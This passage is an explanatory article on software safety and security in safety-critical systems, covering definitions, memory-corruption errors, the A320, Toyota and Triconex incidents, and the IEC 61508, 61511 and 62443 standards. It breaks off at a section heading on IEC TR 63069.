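# Software safety and security in safety-critical systems, and the case for treating them together

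## What safety and security mean for software that can cause harm

Software controls car brakes, airliner flight surfaces, radiotherapy doses and chemical plant valves, and people can die when it goes wrong. Two branches of engineering try to prevent that. Safety engineering developed to deal with accidents caused by worn parts, design mistakes and operator errors. Security engineering developed to deal with attackers who get into a system to steal from it, alter it or stop it. The two branches have separate standards and training. For decades this caused little trouble, because most machines that could hurt someone were not connected to outside networks. Many now are, and engineers disagree about whether the branches should stay separate.

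Part of the disagreement is about words. Many languages use one word for both safety and security, as Chinese does with *anquan*. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), proposes a separate Chinese term for security. The worry is that if a review form has room only for "*anquan* problems", reviewers may check the list of possible accidents and never ask who might attack the system.

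### Hazards, and three ways of being critical

A **hazard** is a state of a system that can lead to death, injury or serious damage. For example, if the flame in an industrial gas boiler goes out and the gas valve stays open, the combustion chamber fills with unburnt gas. This is a hazard even if no spark ever ignites the gas. The US military's system safety standard, which SEBoK (an online handbook of systems engineering) quotes in *System Safety*, makes the same distinction between a dangerous condition and the mishap it could lead to. The distinction is useful because designers can do something about the valve but can't guarantee that there will never be a spark.

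A system is **safety-critical** if its failure can kill, injure or do severe damage. One example is the controller that watches the boiler's flame and closes the valve when the flame dies. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) classes software as safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria: it contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazard occurs, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. The controller's software is therefore safety-critical even if it never has to close the valve.

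**Mission-critical** describes a system whose failure defeats the purpose it was built for, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The software that keeps an uncrewed space probe's antenna pointing at Earth is an example. If it fails permanently, the mission is over, but no one is hurt. NASA classifies uncrewed space software separately from the software of crewed spacecraft, though its definition of "safety-critical" is broader than the ordinary one because it includes mission failure.

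A system or component is **security-critical** if its compromise by an attacker causes a serious loss. One example is Zhao's automated car, which receives software updates by radio. A program on board checks each update's digital signature, the cryptographic proof that it came from the manufacturer. An attacker who gets past that check can install an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception software. The program doesn't control the steering or the brakes, but everything that controls them depends on it. The definition in the *critical component* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise covers both components that deliver or protect mission-critical functions and components that may only introduce a vulnerability.

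These labels overlap. A networked brake controller is safety-critical and security-critical at once.

### What the two have in common

Most later writers start from the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give researchers on fault-tolerant computers and researchers on security a shared vocabulary. They thought the two communities were already converging, because fault-tolerance researchers had realised that ignoring malice left out part of the problem, and security researchers had realised that they concentrated too much on secrecy. In this scheme, safety is one of several attributes, while security combines three: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

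| Attribute | Meaning | What losing it looks like in the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No unauthorised disclosure of information | A competitor copies the plant's production data |
| Integrity | No improper alteration of the system | The temperature limit in the controller's memory changes |
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The boiler stops and will not restart |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or the environment | The boiler explodes |

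Safety and security both require integrity. If a boiler's stored temperature limit jumps from 180 degrees to 1,800, the boiler is dangerous whether a failing chip or an intruder changed the number. *MISRA C, for Security's Sake!* (Bagnara, 2017) describes safety as integrity plus the absence of catastrophic consequences, and security as confidentiality plus integrity plus availability. (MISRA C is a set of rules for writing critical software in the programming language C, and Bagnara belongs to the group that maintains it.) On this account, integrity in safety differs from integrity in security only in whether one thinks of the abnormal conditions as accidental or intended.

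The formula may be too neat. Avižienis and colleagues list integrity as a separate attribute from safety, with good reason. A controller whose program and data are exactly as its designers left them can still blow up the boiler if the designers wrote down the wrong limit. Conversely, a corrupted value that the program never reads again hurts nobody. Integrity also has a narrow and a wide sense. In security, an "improper" alteration means an unauthorised one. In the wide sense, which Avižienis and colleagues prefer, integrity also fails when a cosmic ray flips a bit, which access policies don't cover.

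Two kinds of security loss, leaked secrets and lost availability, can leave a system as safe as before. An attacker who copies a boiler's production data alters nothing, so the boiler runs as safely as it did. An attacker who shuts the gas valve stops a day's production, but a boiler with its gas off is in what NASA calls a safe state, with every dangerous actuator in a harmless position. Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict. An over-sensitive flame detector, for example, makes a boiler very safe but shuts it down often. In other cases, both kinds of loss can threaten safety. The leaked secret might be the maintenance password, and the crew of an airliner at cruising height cannot reach a safe state by switching things off.

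Hankin (2017), in *The interaction between safety and security*, finds the usual contrast between accidents and malicious people incomplete, and proposes instead that safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment. Zhao credits a similar formula to Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety arguments, and adds that it is not a complete definition. It does explain how one event can belong to both fields. An attack that disables a train's brakes is a security failure because the environment harms the system, and a safety failure because the system then harms its environment.

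### Random and systematic faults

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, such as a bug or a broken part. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the error affects the system's external behavior and the system stops doing its job. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

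Engineers sort faults into two kinds. The first, a **random fault**, is a hardware fault that occurs by chance and can be given a failure rate. For example, the contacts of the relay that closes the boiler's gas valve may weld together. Nobody can predict when this will happen, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of relays can say how often it does. Engineers can use that rate to calculate the benefit of adding a second relay. If each relay sticks once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, both stick together once in a million demands.

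A **systematic fault** is a fault built into the design or code, and it appears every time its trigger occurs. Suppose the boiler's program counts seconds in a 16-bit counter, which goes up to 65,535 and then restarts from zero, a little over 18 hours after it began. When the flame dies, the program adds five to the current count and closes the valve once the counter reaches the total. If the flame dies in the last five seconds before the counter restarts, the total is higher than any number the counter can reach, and the valve stays open. Every boiler with this program has the same fault. A second controller with the same program, started at the same moment, fails along with the first, so the failure probabilities can't be multiplied as they were for relays. Avižienis and colleagues write that identical channels rest on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. To protect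 against a repeatable design fault, the channels need separate designs.

Software has only systematic faults. It doesn't rust or wear, and a copy made today behaves like one made ten years ago. Its failures can look random because the trigger may be a rare combination of inputs and internal states that testers can't reproduce. Some programs also get worse the longer they run, for instance by failing to release memory, and recover after a restart. In both cases, the cause is in the code from the start. No one can assign a failure rate to such a fault in advance, because an engineer who knew about it would fix it.

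Even a flawless program can act on wrong data if radiation, a power surge or a decaying chip changes a number in memory. People can also cause such errors on purpose. In one of the attacks that Avižienis and colleagues classify, the attacker heats a computer's memory chips with a hairdryer until the errors open a way past its security.

### Integrity levels

Safety engineers use an **integrity level** to decide how much work should go into finding faults that nobody can count. The level is a grade of required rigour, set by the harm a failure could do. Engineers list the hazards, rate them and grade each function that keeps a hazard in check. For hardware, a higher grade means a lower permitted rate of random failure. For software, it means stricter specification, review and testing, because more careful work is expected to leave fewer systematic faults. "Integrity" has a third sense here,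 the degree to which people can rely on a safety function to work when they need it.

Industrial control uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. They belong to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. For example, if a boiler's flame cut-off is needed less than once a year and is rated SIL 2, its average probability of failing when needed must be below one in a hundred. At SIL 3, it must be below one in a thousand.

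The car industry has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers set the level by judging how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the driver could cope. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed rates worst on all three, so it gets a D.

Aviation's design assurance levels are lettered in the opposite order. Flight-control software whose failure could bring down the aircraft is level A, and a cabin entertainment program that can't affect the flight is level E.

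None of these scales has a rating for how likely someone is to attack.

### How the controllers came to be connected

That omission was reasonable as long as attackers had no way in. An older controller sat in a cabinet, wired to its own sensors and valves, and although a corrupt insider could always tamper with it, a stranger first had to get past the factory gate. Then owners wanted production figures in the office, and manufacturers wanted to diagnose and update equipment remotely. Hankin describes the result as a convergence of the information technology of offices and phones with the operational technology that runs industrial plant. Cars were connected too. Bagnara reports that they made up about a third of new US mobile subscriptions in the first quarter of 2016, and by then the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had hacked a Jeep Cherokee and interfered with its safety functions.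 Connection lets more people supply the input that triggers a dormant fault, even though it adds no bugs to old code. When a boiler flame goes out by chance, it does so during the counter's bad five seconds about once in 13,000 times. An intruder who can read the counter and cut the air supply can cause the open valve on the first attempt. A flaw that an attacker can use in this way is a **vulnerability**.

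Bagnara says that an unsafe system becomes insecure once it is connected, and that an insecure system is unsafe. Neither claim holds in general. A badly fitted guard makes a connected heater unsafe but gives a hacker nothing to exploit. Hankin records an objection to the second claim, that designers can put an insecure component where its effects are too constrained to endanger anyone. Both claims are much harder to dismiss when applied to coding errors in a networked controller.

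### Three positions

Some engineers want to keep safety and security as separate disciplines, with an agreed boundary and an orderly exchange of information between them. Others count attacks among the causes of accidents, so they consider a safety argument incomplete if it ignores attacks. Zhao quotes their slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". A third group wants a single discipline for all serious losses, whether of lives, missions or secrets. NASA's standard is already a step in that direction, since its objectives include both safe and secure software.

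The positions differ on whether the same engineering removes both the flaws that cause accidents and the flaws that attackers use, whether the risk of an accident and the risk of an attack can be measured on one scale, and who decides when a safety requirement conflicts with a security requirement.

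## How one memory error can cause an accident or a break-in

A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes. The number on each box is its address, and the box holds one byte, which is a number from 0 to 255. Nothing in the box shows what the byte represents. A 65 might be a temperature, the letter A (computers store text as numbers, and 65 stands for A), or part of a larger number that fills four boxes, depending on which instruction reads it.

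Programmers rarely deal with addresses. They write a name such as "speed limit", and a compiler, which translates their code into instructions for the processor, reserves some boxes for it. C, the language that has long dominated software for aircraft and small controllers, doesn't check that an instruction stays inside the reserved boxes. If the program's count is four too high, the processor reads or writes four boxes too far along and keeps running.

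**Memory corruption** is an unintended change to data in memory. A program error, a hardware fault or an attacker can cause it.

For example, a controller might run an industrial centrifuge, a machine that spins a bowl of slurry to separate solids from liquid. In its memory, addresses 1000 to 1015 are a buffer, a 16-byte holding area for the latest message from the plant's network. The next four addresses, 1016 to 1019, hold the speed limit, 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Those four bytes can hold any whole number up to about 4.3 billion. The controller checks each requested speed against the limit and refuses anything higher.

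### Writing past the end

The programmers of the receiving code assumed that no message would exceed 16 bytes. Years later, another team added a four-letter site code to the end of each message. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, trace such surprises to a mismatch between the person who designed a software building block and the person who later built a system from it. When a 20-byte message arrives, the receiving code copies all of it, so the first 16 bytes fill the buffer and the other four are written to addresses 1016 to 1019. This is an **out-of-bounds write**, also called a buffer overflow when it runs past the end of a buffer.

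Nobody has filled in the site code yet, so the sending device pads it with the letter A. Each A is stored as a byte with the value 65. Read as a single number, four of these bytes set the speed limit to 1,094,795,585 rpm. No centrifuge can spin that fast, so the limit no longer has any effect.

In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the missing length check is a fault and the wrong limit is an error, but there is no failure yet because the centrifuge still runs at 2,800 rpm. Then an operator who means to type 3,000 types 30,000. Before the error, the controller would have rejected the request. Now it accepts it, and the motor accelerates until it reaches its maximum speed or the bowl bursts.

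Suppose the 20-byte message comes from an intruder who knows how the controller lays out its memory. The intruder sets the last four bytes to 4,500, which looks like a setting an engineer might have chosen, so an operator who glances at the screen has no reason to worry. The intruder then requests 4,500 rpm, and the controller checks the request against the altered limit and approves it. The force on the bowl grows with the square of the speed, so at 4,500 rpm it is 2.25 times the force at 3,000 rpm.

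The same programming mistake causes both the accident and the break-in, but the intruder chooses the four bytes that overwrite the limit. If the bytes were random, the new limit would fall between 3,001 and 10,000 about once in 600,000 overwrites. Almost all the other values would be absurdly high, and a rule that rejects any limit above 10,000 would catch them. Real stray bytes are less evenly spread. Zeros are common, for example, and a limit of zero just keeps the machine still. The same rule would accept the intruder's 4,500. As with the boiler's counter, the odds of an accident are no guide to the danger from someone who can choose the value.

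A 20-byte message can also overwrite something other than a setting. When one part of a program calls another, the processor stores the address where it should resume afterwards. This return address goes in a region of temporary workspace called the stack, often just beyond the called part's own data. Suppose the message buffer is on the stack and the four bytes after it are the return address instead of the speed limit. When the receiving code finishes, the processor tries to resume at address 41414141. Most likely there is no memory there, and the controller crashes. The crash may be harmless if the motor's electronics let the bowl coast to a stop when commands cease, but not if they keep following the last command.

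An intruder can put a real address in the same place, such as the start of the maintenance routine that unlocks the lid for cleaning. The controller would then run this genuine code while the bowl is still spinning. Office computers have several defences that make this harder, but Seidel and Beier (2024) write in *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* that small built-in computers mostly lack them, which turns many ordinary bugs into vulnerabilities.

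### Reading too far, too late or too deep

An **out-of-bounds read** gives a program data that it shouldn't have, but doesn't corrupt memory. Suppose that each 16-byte message carries four speed readings of four bytes, and the code that averages them mistakenly reads five. The fifth value is the speed limit, which is stored right after the message. If another fault makes the bowl turn at 3,500 rpm, the average comes out as 3,400, and an overspeed alarm set at 3,450 doesn't sound. To exploit the same kind of error, an attacker only has to request the latest message and ask for 20 bytes instead of 16. The controller sends back the message and whatever comes after it. Here that is the speed limit, which isn't very sensitive, but it could be a password. The Heartbleed flaw, which became public in 2014, let strangers collect passwords and encryption keys from web servers in this way.

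A **use of freed memory** occurs when a program uses a block of memory it has already given back. Some programs borrow blocks when they need them and return them afterwards. Suppose the controller borrows a block for an incoming message and returns it after handling the message, but the receiving code keeps the address. An operator then changes the speed limit for a new product, and the program stores the new limit in the block that has just been freed. If the receiving code now uses the old address to write the tail of a late message, it overwrites the limit. The accident requires two events in an unlucky order, perhaps within a few milliseconds of each other, so testers may never see it. An intruder who can send thousands of messages can keep trying until the timing is right. Coding rules for critical software often forbid programs from borrowing memory in this way.

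A **stack overflow** happens when a program runs out of temporary workspace, called the stack. It is easy to confuse with the overwritten return address, which also happens on the stack but is caused by a single buffer too small for its contents. In a stack overflow, every part of the program stays within its own space, but together they need more than the stack has. Suppose the centrifuge controller reserves 2,048 bytes for its stack and uses 1,900 in the busiest case the testers found. If a sensor interrupts the processor at that moment, and the code that handles the sensor needs another 200 bytes, the stack extends 52 bytes past its reserved space.

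Seidel and Beier describe where those bytes go on many small controllers. The stack grows downwards through memory towards the program's permanent variables, and nothing stops it from overwriting them. If the speed limit is one of those variables, it changes even though no instruction related to it has run. They point out that this can happen even in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. An intruder can sometimes cause a stack overflow on purpose, with input that makes the program call itself repeatedly.

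| Error | Trigger | Effect | Hazard | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write over the speed limit | A message longer than its buffer | The limit becomes 1,094,795,585, or 4,500 | The bowl can overspeed | An intruder sets the limit |
| Out-of-bounds write over the return address | A message longer than its buffer | The processor resumes in the wrong place | The controller crashes with the bowl spinning | An intruder picks which code runs |
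| Out-of-bounds read | A count or length that is too large | The program uses or sends its neighbour's data | The speed reads low and the alarm stays silent | Secrets leave the controller |
| Use of freed memory | An address kept after the block went back | Two parts of the program share one block | An old message replaces the new limit | An intruder's message becomes the limit |
| Stack overflow | Too many nested calls at one moment | Workspace spills over permanent data | The limit changes with no apparent cause | An intruder forces the nesting |

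After a real incident, investigators usually cannot examine the bytes in memory as they could in a textbook example, because a restart has cleared them. They have to work backwards from what the machine did.

### The Airbus A320 and the stray particle

Radiation can corrupt memory even when a program has none of these errors. In a single event upset, one fast particle from space, or a fragment of one, flips a single bit, one of the zeros and ones that make up a byte. The effect depends on which bit flips. The centrifuge's limit of 3,000 is stored in 32 bits, seven ones and 25 zeros. If a one flips, the limit drops, which is a nuisance. If the last zero flips, the limit becomes 3,001 and nobody notices. But flipping any one of 20 other zeros raises the limit to at least 7,096.

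On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command and it lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants, out of 124 people on board. The crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French air accident investigator BEA, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that raise and lower the nose and bank the aircraft.

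Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, traced the vulnerability to one model of the computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104 and was exposed to a solar flare. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to return to an earlier version before the next flight with passengers. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service, according to *Single Event Upset* by the STCE, a Belgian centre for research on the Sun and its effects on Earth.

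The solar explanation is doubtful because the Sun was quiet that day. *Expert comment* (Ryden and Dyer, 2025) describes Airbus's word "intense" as puzzling, since the aircraft had met only the normal radiation for its altitude. Ryden and Dyer study radiation in aircraft at the University of Surrey, and their research group did record a solar event that briefly raised radiation at cruising height to almost ten times its normal level. But that was on 11 November, twelve days after the incident. STCE considers a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, the most plausible trigger. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, whether or not there is a solar flare. In the slides *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, Dyer, Ryden and colleagues also write that a cosmic ray "probably" caused the grounding.

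Even the particle's role is an inference. STCE reports that Airbus ran different scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except an upset from radiation, so the conclusion depends on how complete the list of scenarios was. EASA has been more reserved. In July 2026 it replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still keeps L104 off the aircraft. The directive gives a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. The NTSB's preliminary findings, from January 2026, refer to a concern with the computer's software design, again as a possible factor, and leave the investigation open.

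An earlier accident gives reason for caution about blaming radiation. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Ryden and Dyer call the two events "uncannily similar", and the slides by Dyer and colleagues list radiation as probably implicated in the Qantas one too. But according to STCE's summary, Australian investigators judged a bit flip extremely unlikely. They blamed spikes of false readings from a sensor unit, together with flight-control software that could mistake two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart for a real change in the aircraft's angle to the air.

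The software is the best clue in the A320 case. Bit flips are routine at cruising altitude, and aircraft designers have planned for them for decades. Dyer and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment that recorded one every 200 flight hours in a modest amount of memory. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, was surprised that the update led to an upset so soon after its release. Daniels, a software safety engineer who worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, says its software kept three copies of every critical value so that it could repair one from the other two. He suspects that L104 introduced a function whose data had no such protection and that the aircraft's other computers didn't cross-check it, but he says this is a guess.

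If he is right, a random fault in a chip had consequences only because the code had a systematic fault. EASA's worst case was an elevator movement that could overstress the aircraft's structure, so this kind of memory corruption is a safety matter. The incident is poor evidence about attackers, though, because nobody has suggested that one was involved, and software that fails to repair a flipped bit does not give anyone a way to flip it.

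### The Toyota trial

The argument over Toyota's throttles is about a stack overflow that may never have happened. In the late 2000s, drivers in the United States reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals stuck, but it was unclear whether the electronics could also be to blame. In these cars, a computer read the pedal's position and decided how far to open the throttle, with no cable running from the pedal to the engine.

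The US road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers spent ten months studying the software, the circuits and the cars, and reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle wide enough to cause a dangerous high-speed runaway. They added that no reasonable amount of testing could prove a system this complex free of such faults, so their failure to find one did not rule one out.

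In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a lawsuit over the September 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry in the state, which injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs. He testified that Toyota had put the program's peak stack use at 41 per cent of the space available, but that the true figure was 94 per cent, even before counting functions that called themselves. He said the memory just past the end of the stack held the operating system's record of which tasks should be running.

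A single changed bit in that record could stop a task. One task calculated the throttle angle and, according to Barr, also ran several of the checks meant to catch a throttle fault. If that task stopped, those checks could stop with it while the throttle stayed where it was. In tests on cars, the plaintiffs' experts deliberately stopped the task and lost control of the throttle. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped might have to lift their foot completely off the brake before the backup would act, which a driver in a runaway car is very unlikely to do.

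Barr said NASA reached its result because it had worked from the 41 per cent figure and wrongly believed that the Camry's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits. That weakens NASA's negative finding, at least for memory corruption, but doesn't establish a positive one. Even 94 per cent leaves the stack inside its limits, so an overflow still needed the extra calls to pile up at the wrong time. The car tests showed what happens after the task dies, but not how often it dies in traffic. Nothing in the wreck recorded the state of the memory.

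The jury found against Toyota and awarded three million dollars in compensation. Toyota disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict covered only one crash, and an American civil jury has to decide only what is more likely than not. But the trial did establish that a serious engineer could read the code and find a believable way for a memory error to cause a death, and that neither side could show afterwards whether this had happened in the crash. Nobody alleged that an attacker was involved.

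### The attack on the Triconex controllers

A plant that handles dangerous chemicals often has one set of controllers to run the process and another, called the safety instrumented system, to shut it down if conditions become unsafe. In 2017 intruders got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which used Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric.

According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that the attackers had gained remote access to the workstation engineers use to program the safety controllers. From there they tried to reprogram the controllers with malware now known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that they had reached the workstation through the process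 control system, which was connected in some way to the safety system.

ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published its account of the flaws as *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018). It classed them as failures to keep operations within the bounds of a memory buffer, rated their severity 9.0 out of 10 and stated that the malware specifically targeted them. An attacker could use them to feed the safety system false information, shut it down or run any code on it.

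The controller's firmware, its built-in software, had two flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-8872* (2018), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one of them. When a control program called a firmware service, the firmware took memory addresses from an area that belonged to the program and didn't verify them. An attacker who altered that area could have data copied anywhere in memory. This is much worse than the centrifuge's buffer overflow, which reaches only adjacent memory.

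GCVE's *CVE-2018-7522* (2018) describes the other flaw, which resembles the overwritten return address. During such a request, the controller saved the processor's working values at a fixed place in memory. An attacker who changed the saved values could gain supervisor-level access, the processor's highest privilege level, and control the state of the system.

An ordinary control program has no reason to tamper with either area, so these flaws might never have caused an accident during the life of the plant. Triggering them takes someone who goes looking for them, whereas a well-meaning colleague can overflow the centrifuge's buffer by adding a site code.

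In August 2017 the controllers compared the program code on their redundant processors, which are supposed to run identical copies, and the check failed. The controllers shut the plant down safely, as designed, and nobody was hurt. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that this failed check led investigators to the malware. StJohn-Green and Wetherill conclude that the attackers had made a mistake. Chemical Processing, drawing on reports by the security companies FireEye and Dragos, also calls the shutdown accidental, because the intruders seem to have wanted the safety system to respond wrongly the next time something went wrong in the plant.

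That aim is inferred from what the malware did, since the attack stopped before anything dangerous happened. The lucky escape is also weak evidence of how well redundancy protects against attacks in general, because comparing processors can only reveal differences between them. If the intruders had loaded the same altered program cleanly onto all of the processors, the comparison would presumably have found nothing wrong.

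The plant had shut down once before. An article reposted on the InfoSec News mailing list dates that shutdown to June 2017, two months before the one that exposed the malware. Staff blamed a mechanical glitch, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its systems.

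## The case for two separate disciplines, and how industrial control standards divide the work

Engineers who want to keep the disciplines apart conclude from the Saudi plant's undetected intruders that hunting for intruders is a job for specialists, not for safety engineers taught to think like attackers. They think the plant needed people who did that job full time and talked to the people in charge of the shutdown system.

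### Why keep two teams

At a fuel depot, for example, a control computer might fill a petrol tank and stop the pump when the tank is 90 per cent full. If it fails to stop the pump, a separate safety controller with its own level switch closes the inlet valve at 95 per cent. A safety engineer reviewing this arrangement wants to know how often the switch sticks, whether the valve can close against the full flow and whether someone wrote the wrong limit into the program. A security engineer wants to know who can log in to the safety controller, whether the maintenance contractor does so from home and what other networks the contractor's laptop connects to.

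The *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), draws the same contrast. Safety engineers concentrate on what a system does and how that could go wrong, while security engineers concentrate on what a malicious person might do, including actions that look irrational to a safety engineer but prepare an attack. Employers have often explicitly told safety engineers not to consider malice. Exaggerating the differences between the two groups would not serve the code's purpose, which is to bring them closer together.

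The two disciplines also rely on different evidence. Failure records for level switches, like those for the boiler's relays, are a good guide to next year's failures, but records of past attacks don't support that kind of forecast. The IET describes an attack that at first only a state had the resources to carry out. Once the method and the weaknesses become known, a novice can do it, and this change can happen very quickly.

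Safety systems are expensive to approve, so owners keep them for decades, and changing their software may mean testing and approving it again. News of flaws arrives much faster. Hunter (2022), in *'til the Next Zero-Day Comes*, counts about five official US advisories a week on industrial control products in 2020 and seven a week in 2021. If the depot needs three months to approve a change to its safety controller, about 90 more advisories appear in that time. Somebody has to read them all, though most will concern other products.

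Installing every fix immediately isn't safe either. Hunter, a safety and security consultant in Sydney, warns that a patch can undo reliability that a control system has gained through years of corrections. He cites a 2010 McAfee antivirus update that disabled office computers around the world. The IET describes a clash between a security culture of fixing problems immediately and a safety culture of fixing them after careful thought. A merged team would need one policy on changes, and either approach would be wrong for much of its work.

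Separation can also make it clearer who is responsible for what. The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, covers only functional safety in its safety specification. It assumes that someone has protected the finished installation and analysed the threats to it, and its compliance tests leave security out. That split is sensible for a supplier, because the maker of a valve controller can't know whether a customer will put it in a locked cabinet or on the same network as the office computers, but the customer can.

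The risk calculation may be the hardest part of safety and security to merge. Suppose a tank would overfill once in 20 years without its safety controller, and the company will accept one overfill in 10,000 years. The controller may then fail on no more than one demand in 500. Engineers can work out failure rates for switches, relays and valves. Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, explains that they can't do this for attacks, because nobody knows all the weaknesses in a system or the skill of potential attackers, and new weaknesses keep appearing. When safety engineers can't establish how likely a component is to fail, they are supposed to assume that it will. If they assume the controller always fails, the calculated rate returns to one overfill in 20 years, however good the valve is, and no design can pass. Hunter would like to integrate the two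 kinds of risk management but doesn't think it practical.

These are good reasons to have two sets of specialists, but not to have two departments that never meet. The IET warns that such departments often report to different managers, so the first person to see the combined risk is too senior to understand the detail. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, had seen assessments so separate that the safety assessor couldn't see the security recommendations. He wanted at least a joint review to decide what takes priority, and Hunter agreed. So even separate disciplines need rules for the boundary between them.

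### The safety standards: IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main industrial standards for both safety and security. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and committees for particular industries write their own versions.

The depot's calculation is typical of how engineers use it. They begin with a hazard and risk analysis, which lists hazards, rates them and derives safety requirements. For the petrol tank, the analysis gives a function (close the valve at 95 per cent) and a target (no more than one failure in 500 demands), which falls in SIL 2. The designers must then show that random hardware faults stay within the target. They must also follow the methods that the standard prescribes for SIL 2 to keep systematic faults out.

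IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, lets a company claim that a function meets its target if the company has met all the requirements, even though nobody can generally put a probability on systematic failures. The company may not claim a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000 for any single system that acts only occasionally, because the committee doubts that anyone can do better with a complex system. These rules concern accidents, so a depot can satisfy all of them and still have a controller that anyone on the network can reprogram.

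IEC 61511 adapts the general standard for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of its main part, with an amendment from 2017. It goes further on security than the general standard, requiring the company to carry out a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessment has to list the devices it covers, the threats to them (human error as well as deliberate attack), the possible consequences and how likely they are, and any extra protection the system needs. The depot's security engineer would therefore have to write down that the contractor can log in from home. Another clause requires a design that can withstand the risks found. For detailed methods, the standard refers readers to security publications.

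### The security standard: IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series on the security of industrial automation and control systems. Its part on risk assessment, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires engineers to define the system and divide it into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. Engineers must then assess the risk to each zone and conduit, set a target security level for each and document the resulting requirements.

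At the depot, the office computers could form one zone, the pump controls a second and the safety controller a third. The conduit out of the safety zone could be a one-way link, so that operators in the control room could see the tank level but neither they nor anyone further out could send a command back. Hunter suggests this arrangement, among others, for protecting safety systems.

The **security level** describes the kind of attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand.

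| Security level | Attacker | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | An operator opens the wrong settings page |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills | A former contractor tries an old password |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control | A criminal group has studied this make of controller |
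| 4 | A highly motivated attacker with sophisticated means and extensive resources | A state agency practises on its own copy of the system |

These levels also run from 1 to 4, but they don't correspond to safety integrity levels. The SIL is a measure of how reliably the valve must close, while the security level depends on which attackers must be kept from interfering with it. If the owner connects the depot to the internet, more attackers can reach the valve's controller, so the target security level may have to rise. The function stays at SIL 2 because the tank and its contents haven't changed.

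The series is too large for safety engineers to master alongside their own work, which supports the argument for specialists. Hunter's counts of the requirements in the published parts add up to about 700, of which 128 deal with managing equipment and other assets.

### Machinery

The standards for factory machines divide the work in a similar way on a smaller scale. IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021) covers the safety-related control systems of machines, such as the light curtain that stops a metal press when someone reaches in. It excludes security measures and refers readers to a separate document, IEC 63074.

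That document began as a technical report in 2019, which IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) replaced with a technical specification, IEC TS 63074. The specification identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that are relevant when an attack could stop a machine from running safely. It covers attacks through remote access, wireless links, portable devices and direct physical connections, among other routes. It excludes attacks that don't affect safety, as well as rewiring the hardware or bypassing a guard by hand, even on purpose. It therefore doesn't cover a worker who jams a switch to speed up production or a saboteur who cuts the switch's wire.

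### The security environment in IEC TR 63069

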